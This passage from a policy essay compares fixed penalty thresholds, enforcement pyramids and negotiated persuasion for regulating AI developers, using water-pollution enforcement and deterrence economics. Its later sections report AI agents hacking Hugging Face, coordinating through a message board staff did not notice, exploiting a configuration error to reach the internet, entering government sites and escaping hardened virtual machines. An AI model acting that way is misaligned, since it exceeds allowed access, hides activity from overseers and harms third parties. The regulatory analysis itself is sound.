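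Penalties escalate in New Jersey but not in California, where a fourth lesser violation carries the same $3,000 penalty as a first serious one. Most of New Jersey's counts include only violations involving the same pollutant at the same discharge point, so unrelated faults do not add up. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Mandatory civil administrative penalties* (2023) directs the environment department to assess these penalties "with no discretion", and within six months for a serious violation. The department may still settle a disputed penalty for as little as half the amount, which Coyne and Metzger call a loophole.

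Letting the first few violations pass may be a mistake. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* that under the Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. This was because the threat against infrequent violators took fewer resources to maintain, since regulators seldom had to carry it out, and not because these violators were more responsive to penalties. That favours a threshold of one for breaches that matter, which is how both states treat serious violations.

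### What happened in California

California's penalties took effect in 2000, but for years the regional water boards did not impose most of them. *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?* (Treves, Lin and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of enforcement in the early 2000s at about 25%. By 2007 the boards had a backlog of more than 12,000 violations at over 450 facilities. They were short of staff and good data, and the law set no deadline. One wastewater manager complained of receiving about six years of violations "all in one lump". In 2008 the state board began offering facilities a quick settlement if they paid without contesting the penalty, and by March 2009 it had addressed 99% of the backlog.

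The delays have since returned. Facilities committed 1,428 violations subject to mandatory penalties in 2024, according to the California State Water Board's *2024 Water Code Section 13385(o) Enforcement Report* (2024). By December 2025 the boards had taken some action on 47% of them and fully resolved 22%. One amusement park, Six Flags Magic Mountain, had 72 violations from that year outstanding. Although the law requires the boards to impose these penalties, a board without enough staff can still fail to do so.

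Treves and colleagues used the 2008 push to test the penalties, because many facilities had never received one before. They built a "synthetic" California, a weighted average of 33 other states that resembled the real one before the push, and compared the two over the following eight years. They measured how far public sewage plants' discharges were above or below their limits for four groups of pollutants. They found no effect for ammonia, solids or biochemical oxygen demand (a measure of organic waste). Pathogens fell, but the drop could have been chance (p = 0.12). Late reports from private companies fell steeply after 2008, though the data did not allow a comparison with other states.

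The most likely explanation is cost. Filing a report on time costs a company almost nothing, whereas one plant operator told the researchers that "you can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000". Another city budgeted about $30,000 a year for fines as a routine expense. The legislature has never raised the $3,000 penalty, despite 81% inflation since 2000. Penalties seemed to matter once they added up. Pismo Beach, a city of about 8,000 people, received roughly $375,000 in penalties between 2000 and 2005, finished a $14 million overhaul of its plant in 2006 and had far fewer violations afterwards. But this is only one city, and local newspapers were also putting pressure on its officials.

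This is the strongest evaluation of either state's rule, but it tests what happened when officials started to enforce an existing rule and does not compare a fixed rule with discretion. Its main result concerns plants whose budgets local politicians control. An earlier dissertation, *Towards Achieving Clean Water Goals*, reported modest decreases in violations between 2000 and 2011, but its regressions had no untreated group to compare with California.

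### New Jersey's falling counts

Penalised violations in New Jersey fell from 2,483 in 1992 to 576 in 2010, and serious violations fell from 847 to 192, according to the state Department of Environmental Protection's *2010 Annual Report of the Clean Water Enforcement Act* (2011). The department reads the fall in serious violations as a sign that facilities were paying close attention to their discharges.

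The penalties may have caused the improvement, but the counts cannot show that they did. The series starts in 1992, after the penalties took effect in July 1991, so it has no baseline from before them. It also has no comparison state, and there seems to be no controlled study of the law. Coyne and Metzger, who credit the penalties with the improvement, also report that the department's inspections of facilities discharging into surface water fell from 2,550 in 1992 to 1,015 in 2000. Facilities report most of their own discharges, so fewer inspections do not necessarily lead to fewer recorded violations, but they do make false reports harder to catch.

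### Objections and replies

Critics expect companies to aim just below the threshold. In California, a plant could exceed a limit for a hazardous pollutant by 19% three times in six months without triggering a mandatory penalty. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% against a limit of 50%, which fits this pattern, although one score cannot show that the company aimed for it. None of the studies of the water penalties tested whether plants did this. Supporters can reply that both states set only a minimum penalty, so regulators can still punish violations below the threshold and impose more than the minimum above it.

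Hiding a breach may be the more serious form of evasion. Facilities' own reports revealed 95% of the violations that California recorded between 2000 and 2014 (Kang and Silveira, 2021, *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*). Until 2004, the state imposed mandatory penalties for excess pollution but not for missing monitoring reports, so a plant with bad results could be better off not sending a report. Supporters of fixed thresholds would make a missing report a serious violation in itself, a rule California adopted.

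Small breaches can also add up to an absurd total. California once charged another $3,000 for every 30 days a report was missing, so a report that was a year late cost about $36,000. In 2010, legislators limited this to one penalty per report until 2014, according to the digest on Plural Policy, and exempted facilities that declared they had discharged nothing. New Jersey lets its department treat several excesses as one violation if one operational fault caused them all, and gives facilities a narrow cure period of ten days after notice to supply data they left out by mistake. A similar counting rule for AI would settle whether OpenAI's missing risk tiers were three violations or twelve.

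A single rule also has to cover very different cases. Paso Robles, a Californian city of about 30,000, received nearly $1 million in mandatory penalties between 2004 and 2016, while its yearly violations rose from about 10 to more than 100. Much of the problem was salt from residents' water softeners, which the city's wastewater plant did not control. Kang and Silveira modeled how California's regulators set penalties and how plants respond. They estimated that most of the variation in penalties for similar violations reflected differences in plants' compliance costs, and that giving every regulator the same preferences would narrow the variation by only 11%. In their model, a single penalty schedule would cut violations by about 6%, but total penalties would rise and the plants that posed a high threat to water quality would violate more.

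The same model also gives some support for fixed thresholds. If regulators placed a high value on clean water and saw almost no drawback to enforcing the law, violations would fall by half and penalties would rise by 77%. Kang and Silveira offer this large effect as an upper limit on the damage that lax regulators might be doing. Their results also come from a state where regulators already had to charge at least $3,000 for many violations, so they show the value of discretion above a fixed minimum.

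California's exceptions for hard cases brought back some of the discretion that the law had removed. Small, poor communities can spend their penalties on repairs, and a regional board can exempt a plant while it works towards new limits. Soda Springs, a ski town, may have avoided $960,000 or more in penalties in this way. Its plant eventually complied after a $19.5 million upgrade. Pismo Beach was not poor enough to qualify for the repair option, so the city had a bill introduced in the state legislature to remove that condition.

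## The case for graduated escalation

Graduated escalation leaves regulators the discretion that fixed thresholds take away, but gives them a series of steps to follow, moving up when a company refuses to comply and back down when it cooperates. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) is the best-known defence of this approach.

### Why companies obey

Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and he found several motives for obeying the law. Some nursing home managers cared only about profit. Others set a minimum standard of care and maximised profit once they had met it, while many church and charitable homes gave the best care they could without going broke. Two owners of otherwise dismal homes kept residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss. The same manager could behave differently from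 one month to the next.

If motives are this mixed, a regulator that relies on one method will mishandle some companies. Companies that care only about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that punishes first insults the managers who meant to comply, and they may stop policing themselves and look for loopholes instead. One nursing home administrator complained that a certain agency's nurses "always assume the worst". Punishment also leaves less time for inspection, and mine inspectors who prosecute at every opportunity spend more time in court than in mines.

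Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. This was an administrator's impression, and Ayres and Braithwaite admit that their own fieldwork cannot show how common each motive is. They argue that a regulator doesn't need to know this if it starts gently and then responds to what the company does.

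They also argue that a friendly start helps regulators find breaches. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, say that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. Inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little. But staff had a reason to talk only if the agency sometimes punished, because informants expected more lenient treatment than the people they informed on. A cooperative manner can therefore raise the expected penalty for a breach by making the breach more likely to be found.

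### Tit-for-tat

The same policy can make sense even if companies care only about money. John Scholz showed this in 1984 by treating regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if they keep cooperating. He recommended that the regulator play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the company's last move.

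Suppose a company's costs in each period are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 4 | 10 |
| Company cheats | 0 | 8 |

Cheating is cheaper in any single period however the regulator behaves, so a company that expected to meet the regulator only once would cheat. Under tit-for-tat, a company that always complies pays 4 every period. One that always cheats pays nothing at first and 8 in every later period, and one that alternates between cheating and complying pays 0, 10, 0, 10, an average of 5. With these numbers, always complying is cheapest if the company's discount factor is above two-thirds, meaning that it gives a cost one period from now more than two-thirds of the weight it gives the same cost today.

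Forgiveness matters as much as retaliation. If the regulator stayed strict forever after one offence, the company would pay 10 for complying and 8 for cheating, so it would keep cheating. Returning to flexible treatment gives the company a reason to reform.

Ayres and Braithwaite name two situations in which starting with persuasion will fail. One is a one-time encounter, such as with a traveller who cheats customs in a foreign country. The other is dealing with a company that responds neither to money nor to duty. Regulators told Braithwaite of nursing home owners who resented inspectors so much that they let the state close them down. Fines do not deter such people, so the regulator needs the power to stop them from operating. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesises that the strategy works better when an agency has an established capacity to align the law and people's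 sense of right and wrong.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew graduated escalation as an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and moves up through a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution and temporary suspension of the company's licence to permanent loss of the licence at the top. The width of each layer represents how often the regulator uses it, so the top is narrow. Ayres and Braithwaite expected the steps to differ between industries.

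The severe sanction at the top makes the milder ones more effective, since a company has more reason to act on a warning letter if it knows what can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expected agencies with harsher powers to use them less. But an agency with only a harsh power is weak. If a broadcasting regulator's one real sanction is to take a television station off the air, the station knows that neither politicians nor the public would accept that penalty for an ordinary offence, so the regulator cannot use it.

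The middle steps also discourage delay. When a regulator will negotiate over every breach, a company may get better terms by holding out. If holding out instead brings larger fines and more frequent inspections, the company is better off complying at once.

By this standard, California's SB 53 lacks a severe enough final sanction, because a developer faces nothing worse than a fine, however often it breaches its own framework.

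Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses that freedom, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules, the state ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the companies do not. The next level is ordinary regulation with discretionary punishment, and the top is regulation with mandatory punishment, which closely resembles a fixed threshold. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore accept automatic penalties, but only for industries that have already failed under gentler systems. SB 53 comes close to enforced self-regulation, except that a developer's framework can take effect without government approval.

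*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that practitioners like the pyramid partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want, even though gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out.

### Graduated sanctions among neighbours

Communities that share a resource which each user is tempted to overuse, such as an irrigation system or a fishery, have developed similar arrangements independently of regulatory theory. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, sets out design principles that long-lasting arrangements of this kind tended to share. One was graduated sanctions, under which users who broke a rule were likely to face a penalty that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence.

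Ostrom found that many users of shared resources spent their own time watching and punishing one another, which standard economic theory would not predict. They also followed costly rules as long as they believed most others did too, so a penalty reassures the other users as well as deterring the offender. Anthropic's chief scientist similarly pointed to what other developers were doing when explaining why the company dropped its commitment to pause.

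The finding is weaker support for escalation than it may seem. Ostrom derived the principles from arrangements that had survived, and these usually also had clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, and rules the users could change. So it is hard to tell how much graduated sanctions contributed to their survival. The users were also punishing their neighbours, whereas the attorney general of California is an outsider to the companies he sues.

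### Inspecting past violators more often

Escalation can also mean more scrutiny without a larger fine. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a model of this in 1988 to explain why American companies seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time even though penalties were rare and small. Connecticut, for example, issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, according to Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*. Those penalties averaged $221 each, or less than $6 per known violation.

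In Harrington's model, the regulator puts companies into two groups, an ordinary group that it seldom inspects and a target group that it inspects often. A company that fails an inspection moves to the target group, and a company in the target group that passes one can move back.

Suppose complying costs a company 10 per period and the law caps the fine at 20. The regulator inspects 10% of the ordinary group and 40% of the target group each period, and the company's discount factor is 0.95. In the target group, the expected fine is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so a company that compared this with the cost of complying would violate.

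But the company also has to consider which group it will be in next period. Let V₁ be the present value of all its future costs if it is now in the ordinary group, and V₂ the same if it is in the target group. If it violates in the ordinary group and complies in the target group, then

V₁ = 0.1 × 20 + 0.95 × (0.9 V₁ + 0.1 V₂)

V₂ = 10 + 0.95 × (0.4 V₁ + 0.6 V₂)

Each equation adds this period's cost to the discounted cost of the state the company enters next. Solving them gives V₁ = 69.0 and V₂ = 84.2.

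Now suppose the company is in the target group and violates once more before returning to this plan. It pays an expected fine of 8 and is certain to stay in the target group, so its total cost is 8 + 0.95 × 84.2 = 88.0. Complying costs 84.2, so it complies. By spending 10, it avoids the expected fine of 8 and gains a 40% chance of returning to the ordinary group, which is worth 0.95 × 0.4 × (84.2 − 69.0) = 5.8. Economists call the extra incentive leverage. More generally, a company with compliance cost c complies in the target group if

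c − p₂F ≤ β × p₂ × (V₂ − V₁)

where p₂ is the inspection rate in the target group, F is the fine and β is the discount factor.

In the ordinary group the company violates, because the expected fine is only 2 and the risk of moving to the target group adds only 1.4. Each period it has a 10% chance of moving from the ordinary group to the target group, and a 40% chance of moving back. Over time it therefore spends 20% of its periods in the target group, and it complies only in those periods. The average inspection rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If the regulator inspected all companies at that rate, the expected fine would be 3.2 and the company would never comply. The regulator would have to raise the uniform rate to 50% to make it comply all the time.

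#### Improving the result

The regulator can do better by not fining violators in the ordinary group and only moving them to the target group. This makes returning to the ordinary group more attractive and raises the resulting incentive from 5.8 to 7.2. The regulator therefore has a reason to let a first violation pass without a fine, even when a company cares only about money.

Making it harder to leave the target group also raises compliance, up to a point. Suppose the original fines apply but the regulator releases only 13% of the target-group companies that pass an inspection. The company still complies while in the target group, though only just, and now spends about 66% of its time there. The average inspection rate rises to about 30%, which would still produce no compliance if the regulator inspected every company at that same rate.

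#### Where the model falls short

Even so, the company in the original example violates 80% of the time. The companies the regulator treats well are breaking the law, while those under suspicion are obeying it.

The advantage also depends on compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that Harrington's results rely heavily on all companies being identical and the regulator knowing their costs. With the numbers above, a company whose compliance cost is 3 would always comply if every company were inspected at the same 16% rate, because the expected fine is 3.2. Under the two-group system, it would violate in the ordinary group, where the expected fine is 2, and comply only 20% of the time overall. An industry of such companies would comply less often under targeting.

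Some economists have proposed a third group for habitual offenders, which companies can never leave. The threat of being put there can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes fail a compliant company by mistake, every company eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect them all constantly. A strikes rule has the same flaw if strikes never expire, since any company that operates for long enough will reach the limit.

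Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who earned real money. In the version closest to the example above, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the target group was 150, but a student in that group who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the ordinary group. The model predicted that everyone would comply in the target group and nobody would in the ordinary one. Students chose to comply 63% of the time in the target group and 11% in the ordinary group, so they responded to leverage, but less sharply than the model predicted. Companies with lawyers may calculate better than students. Field evidence is harder to interpret because nobody knows what uninspected companies did.

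Harrington's model is also only one explanation of the puzzle. Heyes and Rickman argue in *Regulatory Dealing* that regulators may overlook violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Under either explanation, Heyes notes, when a regulator deliberately lets some violators off, private groups may undo its strategy by suing those violators. A developer that knows a nonprofit will sue it whatever the regulator decides has less to gain from the regulator's good opinion.

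### Why economists find escalation puzzling

Almost every legal system punishes repeat offenders more severely, but economists have struggled to justify this. In the standard theory, the best penalty makes the offender's expected cost equal to the harm:

penalty = harm ÷ probability of detection

The offender's record does not appear in the formula. Illegal waste does the same damage whether the company has dumped once or ten times.

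Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, found a narrow reason to take an offender's record into account. If a record raises later penalties, people have an additional reason not to offend now. In their two-period model, it may be best to give the maximum penalty to young first-time offenders and old repeat offenders, and to be lenient only to people first caught late in life. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, points out that the fine then never rises for any individual offender, since someone caught twice pays the maximum both times and leniency rewards a long clean record.

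*A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2001) showed that the optimal fine is sometimes the offender's entire wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second. The offender's wealth is fixed, so a larger second fine means a smaller first one. If the chance of detection is p, an offender pays the first fine with probability p but pays the second only after being caught twice, with probability p². The same amount of money therefore deters more in the first fine than in the second.

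Suppose a company gains 10 from each breach and has 110 to lose. If the first fine is 110 and the second is zero, the regulator has to catch 10% of breaches to deter the company completely. With two fines of 55, the regulator has to catch 18%. With escalating fines of 22 and then 88, it has to catch 45%, because at a lower rate a single breach is profitable.

This result depends on fines that threaten the offender's entire wealth. Fines under the American AI laws do not, because they are capped for each violation. Emons notes that when a cap applies to each period separately, the best policy is usually to charge the maximum every time. By that reasoning, New York should have set a $3 million maximum for first violations as well as later ones.

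Emons later found in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (2004) that a government would stick to a policy of not punishing a second offence after the first had happened, if the gain and the harm from the offence are not too large. Otherwise, equal penalties are best.

Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, made the puzzle harder by arguing that regulators are more likely to catch companies they have caught before. Regulators know how these companies work and who to ask, and they choose whom to audit partly from past records. If a violation does $200 of harm and the regulator catches 20% of new offenders, the right penalty is $1,000. If it catches 30% of past offenders, their penalty should be only $667. Dana thinks the argument is strongest for regulatory offences, which often stay hidden without an audit. People who have just been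 caught tend to overestimate their chances of being caught again, which is another reason for a lower penalty.

Dana's argument is weaker when the law caps fines at a low level. If the cap in this example were $500, both offenders should pay $500, because both ideal penalties are above it. The theory's goal is also to prevent only offences that do more harm than good, whereas Harrington's regulator wants as much compliance as its budget and the cap allow. That regulator deliberately makes detection more likely for past offenders because it cannot raise the fine.

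The lower steps of a pyramid could also make misconduct more profitable, and so increase the harm, if a company never expects to reach the upper ones. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that discounts for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes can have this effect when deterrence is weak.

### Mistakes, doubt and learning

The best replies to the economists do not assume that every punished company knowingly broke the law, because regulators make mistakes. If a regulator wrongly finds against a compliant company 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will do so twice in a row only 0.25% of the time. A somewhat lower first penalty and a higher second one can therefore deter just as well while penalizing compliant companies less. Emons reports that economists who modeled such mistakes found that the best penalty for repeat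 offenders is only slightly higher than for first offenders.

Even law-abiding companies sometimes breach rules by accident. In *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, Emons adds accidents to the earlier model and finds that rising penalties are the best policy when the gain from offending is large. They make honesty more attractive because an honest company seldom has a second accident, so it seldom pays the higher fine. When the gain is small, falling penalties are still better.

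Some offenders may not know that they are breaking a rule. Miceli (2023), in *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties*, divides offenders into those who stop once they learn that an act is illegal and those who calculate. A light first penalty is enough for the first group, and a heavy second one stops the calculators from repeating the offence. In the simplest version, this beats a heavy penalty for everyone only if the share of unknowing offenders is at least

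h ÷ (h + cb)

where h is the harm from an offence, b is the offender's gain, and c is what it costs society to impose each unit of punishment. The model assumes that the gain is smaller than the harm. So unless punishing costs society more than it costs the offender, more than half of all offenders must be acting in ignorance.

A light first penalty can also reveal what kind of offender the regulator faces. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, assume that regulators cannot see how much an offender gains illegally, so a repeat offence is evidence that the gain is high. Even then, harsher penalties for repeat offences may be best in only one of the four cases they consider. Another case may favour milder penalties, and two favour no change. Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, suggests that offenders may learn too, becoming better at avoiding detection.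 This would justify harsher penalties for repeat offences and conflicts with Dana's claim that repeat offenders become easier to catch.

In Miceli's 2012 model, a regulator that starts with no penalty lets everyone offend once, so escalation is worthwhile only if it saves more in punishment costs than the first offenses cause in harm. This condition is hard to meet for safety commitments, because the first breach could be skipping the test that would have found a dangerous capability. It is easier to meet when the breach is a late report.

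For AI developers, the argument from honest mistakes is more plausible than the argument from ignorance. A developer with its own lawyers knows what its framework says because it wrote the framework, but the wording may still be unclear. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex on the grounds that its wording was unclear. A regulator that doubted the company's reading could respond to the first case with a public ruling on what the promise means and a small fine or none. After that ruling, another release on the same reading would be hard to call a mistake. xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty was much clearer, so a developer that broke a similar rule would have a weak claim to a lenient first response.

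## The case for negotiated persuasion

In an enforcement pyramid, regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher measures if a company keeps breaching the rules. Supporters of negotiated persuasion would stay with persuasion for most companies. They treat a second or third breach as a reason to ask again what is going wrong, and they think a regulator that imposes a penalty usually loses more in information and goodwill than it gains in deterrence.

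### Why inspectors bargain

The best-known American statement of this view is *Going by the Book* (1982), by the political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan. In the 1970s, American legislators worried that agencies had grown too friendly with the industries they supervised, and they pushed inspectors to enforce rules to the letter. Bardach and Kagan interviewed inspectors and managers and concluded that strict enforcement often produced what they called regulatory unreasonableness. A rule that made sense for an industry as a whole could require a particular factory to spend money preventing a hazard it did not have, while the inspector ignored a real danger that no rule mentioned.

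They describe good inspection as a trade. The inspector can offer extra time, overlook a trivial fault, explain the reason for a rule, or pass on how another company solved the same problem. In return, managers show the inspector their records, admit to problems and fix things the law does not require them to fix. An inspector who must write up every violation has nothing to offer. Managers then answer only the questions they are asked and contest each citation, and companies learn methods of legal resistance from one another.

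Companies also break rules for different reasons, and Kagan and John Scholz, whose tit-for-tat model underlies much of the case for escalation, identified three in a 1984 essay. Some companies calculate that breaking a rule is profitable, some think the rule is wrong, and some are too badly organised to comply. A fine may deter the first group. The second needs a regulator who will listen and perhaps change the rule, and the third needs one who acts more like a consultant, because a fine does not give a company the procedures it lacks.

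Keith Hawkins, a British scholar of law and society, reached similar conclusions in *Environment and Enforcement* (1984) after observing the field officers who policed water pollution in England. The officers seldom prosecuted, because they had to deal with the same factories for years, relied on them for warnings of accidental spills, and regarded a court case as a sign that their own work had failed. They rarely took a polluter to court just for exceeding a pollution limit. Usually the polluter had also acted deliberately or carelessly, or had refused to cooperate.

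Both books give better evidence of how inspectors work than of whether their work succeeds. Hawkins did not compare rivers policed by officers who bargained with rivers policed by strict officers, and officers who dislike going to court have a motive to believe that it does not help.

### Developers know more than regulators

The information argument may be stronger for AI than it was for rivers, because an officer could sample the water, while only the developer can see most of what its unreleased models do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) acknowledge that the public relies on large developers for its knowledge of AI risks, and they expect this to continue even under strong regulation with many more independent auditors.

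They warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have "quite perverse incentives" not to investigate or disclose those properties. They are discussing which companies a law should cover, and they take no position on how harshly to punish breaches. But the same incentive arises whenever a developer would lose money by finding a danger. Holden Karnofsky described this incentive at Anthropic, where the only cost came from the company's own promise to pause.

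Some arithmetic shows how much a regulator might gain by bargaining. Suppose a developer breaches its safety framework, and the breach causes an incident that California's SB 53 requires it to report. The maximum fine is $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for hiding the incident. If outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering what happened, hiding it carries an expected penalty of

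0.1 × ($1 million + $1 million) = $200,000

A company that reports a breach and pays the full fine loses $1 million, while a company that hides one expects to pay about $200,000, so a company that considered only fines would stay silent. If the attorney general settled reported breaches for slightly less than $200,000, the company would report. He would learn about every breach instead of one in ten, and he would give up almost no deterrence because the expected fine would barely change. Complete forgiveness would remove the fine for any company that reported its breach. SB 53 lets him settle for less because $1 million is only the maximum, but the developer has to trust him to do so.

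California's lawsuit may teach other developers not to admit failures, because the state is now using OpenAI's own admission that it lost control of its agents against the company. Supporters of persuasion could also cite OpenAI's allegedly thin answers to the state's subpoenas, since Bardach and Kagan expected companies to respond in much this way to legalistic enforcement. A sceptic would say that the answers were thin because OpenAI had more to hide than most companies.

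### Unsettled standards and voluntary participation

A regulator also needs to know what good practice is before it can punish a company for departing from it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings previously unseen behaviour. A regulator could agree on a first version with a developer now and ask for more as the methods improve, whereas a statute based on today's version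 might need amending within a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that today's state laws still use. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1-mini, a small model that used more computation to reason through each question. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting the operations is also hard, because developers restart failed training runs and use other models to generate training data, and a rule has to specify whether that computation counts.

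Much of the federal system depends on companies choosing to take part. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the framework the White House agreed with developers in August 2026 lets them submit a new model for government review for up to 30 days before release, during which their own employees may have only limited access to it. Taking part is already a sacrifice when a few weeks can matter competitively. If the review could also produce evidence for a fine, a developer would have good reason to skip it.

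The libertarian Cato Institute has welcomed the voluntary approach, with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the commitments that the White House and leading developers released that autumn "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought they left questions unanswered. He had been harsher about the August framework, which the administration refused to publish. In comments reproduced in the institute's *Cato's Londoño*, he complained that officials had overlooked the purpose of the rules.

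The European Union began with a cooperative period. Its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. By Mätzler's account, the AI Office was cooperative during that year. Companies had time to ask questions and put their documents in order, and they knew when fines would become possible.

### OpenAI stops its own training

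The strongest recent example for this view is from August and September 2026, when OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and then held one back from release, although no law or court required it to do either.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, which the company announced on 18 August. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet until it had checked each use. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones continued.

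OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks partly because of a new model called Astra. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at this level. If so, OpenAI kept a costly safety commitment that no regulator could have enforced quickly. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computation it monitored, and said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

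The events also fit the idea that many breaches come from incapacity. OpenAI had not applied its closest monitoring to every run that used tools, and its staff seem not to have known that the agents had built a message board to coordinate their hacking. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought this inexcusable and told Forlini that following agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". Hawkins's officers made a similar judgement about polluters, and their decision to prosecute often depended on whether the polluter had been unlucky or careless.

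The new safeguards did not hold for long. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models again on 20 September and announced on 23 October that it had resumed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted the September pause as the second in three months.

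On 28 September, with the second pause still in force, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A month later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI described moving its training to an offline environment and using its strongest models to attack the barriers. Those models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, the kind of faults an outside inspector would struggle to find.

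### How voluntary were the pauses?

OpenAI was under official pressure for most of this period.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents attack Hugging Face, and it restricts its research systems | |
| 3 August | | Fifteen state attorneys general ask it to stop its hacking tests |
| 18 August | Announces the first pause | |
| 24 August | | Alabama announces a subpoena |
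| Around the end of August | | California announces a formal investigation |
| 20 September | Begins the second pause | |
| 28 September | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | | California serves its subpoena |
| 23 October | Announces that frontier training has resumed | |

OpenAI's first restrictions probably owed little to officials, because they came right after the attack and before the attorneys general wrote. The cause of the second pause is less clear. The subpoena cannot have caused it, because the pause began nine days earlier, but the investigation behind the subpoena was already open, and California's attorney general said he had been "engaged with this incident since the start", as Shopifreaks reported. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had by then demanded answers about what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight". There were also reports of a federal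 investigation by the end of September, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also had commercial reasons for care. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, although delays to new models could hurt a share sale as much as another accident could.

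Anthropic, by contrast, said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It too had stopped some training and evaluations after incidents with its models and had resumed most of them by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each company decided for itself when to stop, how much to stop and when it was safe to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

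### Persuasion with and without a sanction in reserve

We cannot tell from the episode how much the threat of sanctions mattered, and supporters of persuasion disagree about this. Bardach and Kagan wanted inspectors to be tough with companies that acted in bad faith. Hawkins's officers used the threat of prosecution to bargain, even when they knew their agency would hesitate to prosecute. They saw a rarely used sanction as part of what makes negotiation work. The EU's arrangement works on the same principle, because the Commission can make a company's negotiated commitments binding and fine it if it does not comply.

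Neither the White House Accord nor the August framework has sanctions in reserve, so their supporters have to rely on reputation, customers, and companies' own fear of an accident. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that the August framework was "not a handshake deal with tech companies" and could not work if only those companies knew what was in it. Secrecy is a particular problem for persuasion without sanctions, because a company's reputation cannot suffer for breaking a promise that nobody outside the negotiations has read.

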